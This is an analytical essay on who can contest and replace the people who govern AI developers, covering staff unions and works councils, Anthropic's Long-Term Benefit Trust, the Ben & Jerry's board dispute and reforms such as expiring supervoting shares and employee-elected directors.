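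Organised rivals are the rarest of the printers' advantages. The Amazon Labor Union has had a reform group, but there is no public record of competing parties in the Alphabet Workers Union. At Google in Britain, Prospect is recruiting from a workforce that Unite and the CWU have also tried to organise. Employees there can choose between unions for now, but they will have less choice in any bargaining unit where one union wins recognition. France has the most durable competition, because several national unions can nominate candidates at Mistral even if most of its staff belong to none of them.

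Employees of AI developers are better placed to communicate independently of their employers. Many know people at other developers from university, conferences and earlier jobs, and they can organise through private messages instead of company systems. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that Sofia Liguori joined the DeepMind union drive after a departing colleague put her in touch with the organisers.

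Contracts can still stop people from criticising their employer in public. When Liguori resigned in October 2026, she revealed that DeepMind researchers' contracts barred them for life from disparaging the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind plans to amend the clause. OpenAI's former exit agreements contained similar restrictions on criticism.

The organisers at DeepMind have partly modelled their campaign on a Serbian student movement without named leaders. Anonymity protects them from retaliation, and the promise in Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* not to give Google the signatories' names offers similar protection. But election candidates eventually have to tell voters who they are. A leaderless campaign can win union recognition and still leave members with little basis for choosing between candidates.

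AI researchers would lose little by giving up union office. Workplace representatives usually keep their ordinary jobs, and a full-time union official would probably earn much less than a researcher at a frontier developer. The difficulty may therefore be finding people willing to take the posts, rather than getting them to leave, which was the problem Michels described.

The greater risk is that challengers lose their original jobs. The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) reports that Google fired 28 employees in 2024 after protests against its contract with the Israeli government. SpaceX, xAI's owner, dismissed eight people in 2022 after an open letter criticising Elon Musk. Rockstar fired 31 union members a year before its recognition vote, and a tribunal has yet to rule on whether that was lawful. British and American law protects most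 employees from dismissal for union activity, but an employer can give another reason, and a legal case can take years.

Many AI researchers could quickly find another well-paid job, which makes dismissal less frightening. But they would still lose a seat reserved for the old employer's workforce, and they might forfeit unvested shares. An individual candidate for a works council also can't count on a job offer like the one Microsoft made to OpenAI's staff in November 2023.

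### The five measures applied

Elected employee bodies are open to more people than the boards and trusts, and no founder can outvote everyone else. But almost no election results are public for staff who develop AI. The clearest example of a contest is Amazon's warehouse union, which represents a very different group of workers.

| Measure | Alphabet Workers Union's board | Google's German works councils | Mistral's staff committee | Amazon Labor Union's officers |
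| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may nominate | Union members | Employees and unions | Unions in the first round; eligible employees can stand in the second | Union members |
| Who decides | Union members | Employees at each site | Employees, in separate groups by type of job | Union members |
| Smallest group able to replace a majority | Roughly half of those voting | Roughly half of those voting, every four years | Roughly half of those voting, normally every four years | Roughly half of those voting |
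| Contests observed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Reform group won the presidency in 2024 |
| How departures came about | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Founding president did not stand again |

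## Would more contestable bodies govern AI better?

People in contestable seats have to answer to whoever can replace them, so whether contests improve decisions depends on what the voters want. Suppose that delaying a model would cost its developer's shareholders $2 billion and spare everyone else $10 billion of harm. Directors would have a reason to release the model if they needed shareholders' votes, and to delay it if they needed the public's. Members of a body that fills its own seats could do either. They might weigh the costs well, but they could also delay a model that would have harmed nobody.

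### Too little resistance, or too much

Many recent legal scholars expect the people who protect an AI company's mission to give in to pressure for profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, concludes that this may be inevitable. It calls employees who receive shares "superstakeholders" because they will tend to care more about profit than about the mission. Gad Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2025) identifies other sources of pressure, including investors who pay in stages and founders too valuable to lose. Ronit Levine-Schnur and Moran Ofir argue in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap* (2026) that directors appointed to serve the public usually lack financial leverage, so their influence is largely symbolic.

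OpenAI's mission statement has changed in the predicted direction. The 2015 version described research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and OpenAI dropped those words in 2019. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" in its 2025 restructuring. But the charter of OpenAI Group now requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety and security matters, which is a stronger instruction than the word "safely" was.

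The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) warn in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* about "guardians", people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. A company can reward directors for profit, but it has no comparable way to reward them for benefiting humanity. Guardians therefore answer to nobody and have no incentive to be effective. They may harm investors and set back their own mission at the same time, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

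Fried and Reiter's remedy is a "kill switch", their name for the power of a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders to end the trust without the trustees' consent. They expect it to work mainly as a threat, because trustees who know that investors can dismiss them will back down before investors are angry enough to do it. They doubt that investors would use this power if humanity really were in danger, since investors would fear public criticism or government intervention.

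### The Ben & Jerry's case

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board on which nine of the eleven directors elected their colleagues and successors. Only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed. The nine oversaw the brand's integrity and social mission, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. For two decades, the two sides kept their disagreements private.

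In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The directors objected to sales in the occupied territories, but Israeli law did not let Zinger refuse to sell there while still selling in Israel. Several American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. Unilever settled with him in June 2022 by giving him permanent rights to the business under Hebrew and Arabic brand names, which left the directors with no power to stop the sales.

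The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever twice. In December 2025 Unilever completed a spin-off of its ice cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which imposed a retroactive nine-year limit on the directors' service. This removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only Magnum's two appointees on the board. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

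Some of the damage that Fried and Reiter describe probably had other causes. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results that week. Its chief executive announced his retirement in 2022 after a failed attempt to buy the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. The directors also won some concessions from Unilever, which agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups, and later to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or support for the farmers. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

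*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's, that an unrestrained parent company endangers a company with a social mission. On this view, the directors failed because they had too little power. They could object to the Israeli deal, but Unilever controlled the assets and transferred them anyway.

### How much can three companies prove?

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with profit-seeking investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. At the first two, investors had no kill switch, and the arrangement broke down publicly.

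OpenAI does not fit well as an example of irremovable directors, because its staff forced most of the board out within five days in 2023. More secure directors might have kept Sam Altman out, although the company might then have collapsed. The directors also may not have been acting for the mission. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found a breakdown in trust, and Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have had reasons other than safety.

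Anthropic's calm record is also weak evidence that the kill switch works. Ben & Jerry's went 21 years before its breakdown, and OpenAI about five years after it took on investors. That is two breakdowns in 26 years, or roughly 7.7% a year. At that rate, the chance of a third company getting through its first three years without one is:

(1 − 0.077)³ = 79%

Anthropic would therefore probably have avoided a breakdown by May 2026, when the paper appeared, even without a kill switch. The trust's appointees also did not form a board majority until April 2026, so there had been little for the kill switch to restrain. Fried told Gioino that others might copy the structure if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

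A wider sample would include foundation-controlled companies such as the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter set it aside because the foundation needs the company's profits to pay for medical research, so its interests mostly match those of investors. But research on such companies can still help in designing governance structures. Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen (2021) found that Danish foundation-owned companies performed better financially where the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's managers. OpenAI has done the reverse by putting most of the Foundation's directors on the Group's board.

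### Is the trust powerless?

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published on his site AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the trustees might be unable to do anything stockholders disliked, even if the stockholders never used their power, because the threat could be enough. Fried and Reiter like the power for this reason, but he distrusted it. He accepted that perhaps somebody should be able to overrule the trust, and his main complaint was that Anthropic had kept the terms secret.

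Later disclosures changed some of his premises. Anthropic had not then said who its directors were or whether the trust had elected any, but it now discloses both. He also worried that Amazon and Google might own enough shares to make a supermajority easy to reach, but their Class N shares generally carry no vote. His main complaint still applies, because Anthropic has not published the trust agreement.

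The founders' 50.1% vote has since changed who might use the "kill switch", the power to end the trust. Fried and Reiter wrote before Anthropic added that vote, and estimated that the seven founders each held slightly less than 2% of the equity. They noted that even then the founders could make it harder for other investors to use the kill switch. If using it now depends on the general shareholder vote, other investors can't do so without the founders, although Libnanews notes that the trust's share has its own amendment conditions.

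Fried and Reiter wanted guardians to answer to people whose money was at stake. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, its trustees answer partly to founders who have pledged most of their shares to charity. The founders might therefore tolerate expensive safety measures that other investors would not, but they might still overrule trustees who criticised how they ran the company.

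The trust also has few ways to intervene other than replacing directors. Fried and Reiter read the charter in force before the listing and found that the trust had a right to five days' notice of certain major transactions but no general veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), by contrast, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions.

### Should founders be removable?

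Founders who cannot lose a shareholder vote can accept a lower share price in return for a safer product. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", The Straits Times reports. It also warns investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its purpose.

But founders' votes do not protect them from competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic relaxed its policy of pausing work on models it considered dangerous, and said it would not pause if a rival had released a comparable or better model. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow frontier development unless the whole industry does. Fried and Reiter similarly argue that guardians at one or two companies achieve little if rivals without guardians take up the projects those companies abandon.

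Protected founders can also ignore shareholders who want more caution. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activists who had raised them at its annual meetings. Mark Zuckerberg had enough votes to defeat any proposal they made.

Some large shareholders have financial reasons to care about harm outside the company. Madison Condon argued in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), using climate change as her example, that investors who own shares in nearly every company lose money when one company damages the others. Suppose the $10 billion of harm in the example above would fall entirely on other listed companies, and an index fund owns 5% of each of them and of the developer. Delaying the model would cost the fund $100 million and save it $500 million.

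The fund would have no such reason to prevent harm to people who own no shares. Shareholders who can remove a reckless founder can also remove a cautious one. Fried replies that a company should not design its governance around its current leaders, because nobody can know what their successors will be like. That argument supports making founders removable, but it applies equally to the shareholders who would remove them.

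### A say for employees or the public

Employees often know more than investors about what a developer is building and where its safeguards are weak. But many also own shares, and OpenAI's staff used their power in 2023 to bring back the chief executive. A secret ballot might have gone differently from an open letter whose signatories colleagues could see, but employees with shares would still have had a financial motive to bring him back.

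From 2009 Facebook let users vote on changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, nearly nine in ten of them against the company's proposals, which included abolishing the voting system. Facebook had around a billion users, so a binding result required about 300 million votes, and the company adopted the changes.

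Elected officials can act for the public without such high turnout, but they respond to the people who elect them. In 2002, the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey and funds a school for poor children planned to sell the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because it might harm the local community, and the trust abandoned it. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008) estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust. The attorney general may have been right to protect local jobs, but he did so partly at the schoolchildren's expense. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but the attorneys general who oversee its nonprofit are elected only by voters in California and Delaware.

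### Five possible reforms

| Reform | Who may nominate | Who decides | Smallest group able to replace a majority | Contests observed | How departures came about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry date for supervoting shares | No change | Ordinary shareholders gain power from founders | Usually grows from the founders to a coalition of investors | Could rise | Shareholders could vote directors out |
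| Published trust agreement | No change, but outsiders would know the rule | No change, but outsiders would know the rule | Outsiders could calculate it | No direct effect | Outsiders would know the grounds for removal |
| Fixed terms for trustees | No change | No change | No change | No direct effect | More departures on a known date |
| Nomination rights for outsiders | Outsiders gain the right | No change unless the rules reserve seats | No change unless the rules reserve many seats | Could rise | Little change where founders control the vote |
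| Elected employee seats | Employees gain the right for their seats | Employees, for their seats | Depends on how many seats they get | Could rise | Employees could vote their directors out |

The American software company Twilio listed in 2016 with supervoting shares that expired after seven years. They lapsed in June 2023, activist investors pressed for changes, and the founder, Jeff Lawson, left as chief executive and director in January 2024. A partner at an activist fund joined the board that spring. Lawson might have left anyway because Twilio's growth had slowed, but he could no longer rely on his own votes to stay.

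Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, reported in 2018 that seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent supervoting shares were worth less than companies whose supervoting shares had an expiry date. Founders who accept an expiry date may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the date raised the companies' value.

An expiry date would affect Zuckerberg, who has 14% of Meta's capital, much more than it would affect Elon Musk. If Musk still had 40% of SpaceX's capital and every share had one vote, he would keep a majority of the votes cast whenever fewer than two thirds of the other shares were voted. At Anthropic, an expiry date would open only the three seats outside the trust's control.

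Publishing governance agreements helps outsiders check whether a company is keeping them. California and Delaware published their conditions for OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, so outsiders could check whether the company had met the deadline for reducing the overlap between its two boards. They can't check the safety committee's powers in the same way, because OpenAI has not published the resolution that defines them. For Anthropic, publication would be the easiest of these reforms, since it would take no power from anyone. But it would not settle every dispute. Ben & Jerry's founding documents called its mission "nonpartisan", and the two sides still disagreed about what the directors could do.

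A term limit can make members leave without giving outsiders any say in who replaces them. In 2016 the Hershey trust agreed with Pennsylvania's attorney general to limit its board members to ten years, but the board continued to choose new members itself. At Ben & Jerry's, the owner used a term limit to remove opponents. A longer, non-renewable term would make Anthropic's trustees less dependent on their colleagues than the present one-year terms do.

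**Outside nominations.** Italian law goes further than most by reserving a board seat for minority shareholders as well as letting them nominate candidates. Since a 2005 reform, at least one director of each listed company has had to come from a list unconnected to the one that won the most votes, if shareholders submit such a list. Minority investors can therefore win a seat even where one shareholder has a majority. They can win more where no shareholder has a majority. In 2018, the hedge fund Elliott's list won ten of the fifteen seats at Telecom Italia, defeating the largest shareholder's list. The right to nominate alone would achieve much less at Meta or SpaceX, where the founder could defeat every nominee.

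Danish law lets employees of larger companies elect half as many directors as shareholders do. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's controlling foundation disagreed with the company's board over who should sit on it. The chair and six other directors stepped down, and the foundation's chair took over as chair of the board. The directors elected by employees could not stop the foundation, but they stayed, so the new board still had members the foundation had not chosen.

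Applying the Danish rule to Anthropic's seven existing seats, and rounding up, would add four directors elected by employees. The trust would then elect four of the eleven directors, losing its guaranteed majority, and the founders would control the election of the other three. If each group's directors voted together, any two groups could outvote the third.
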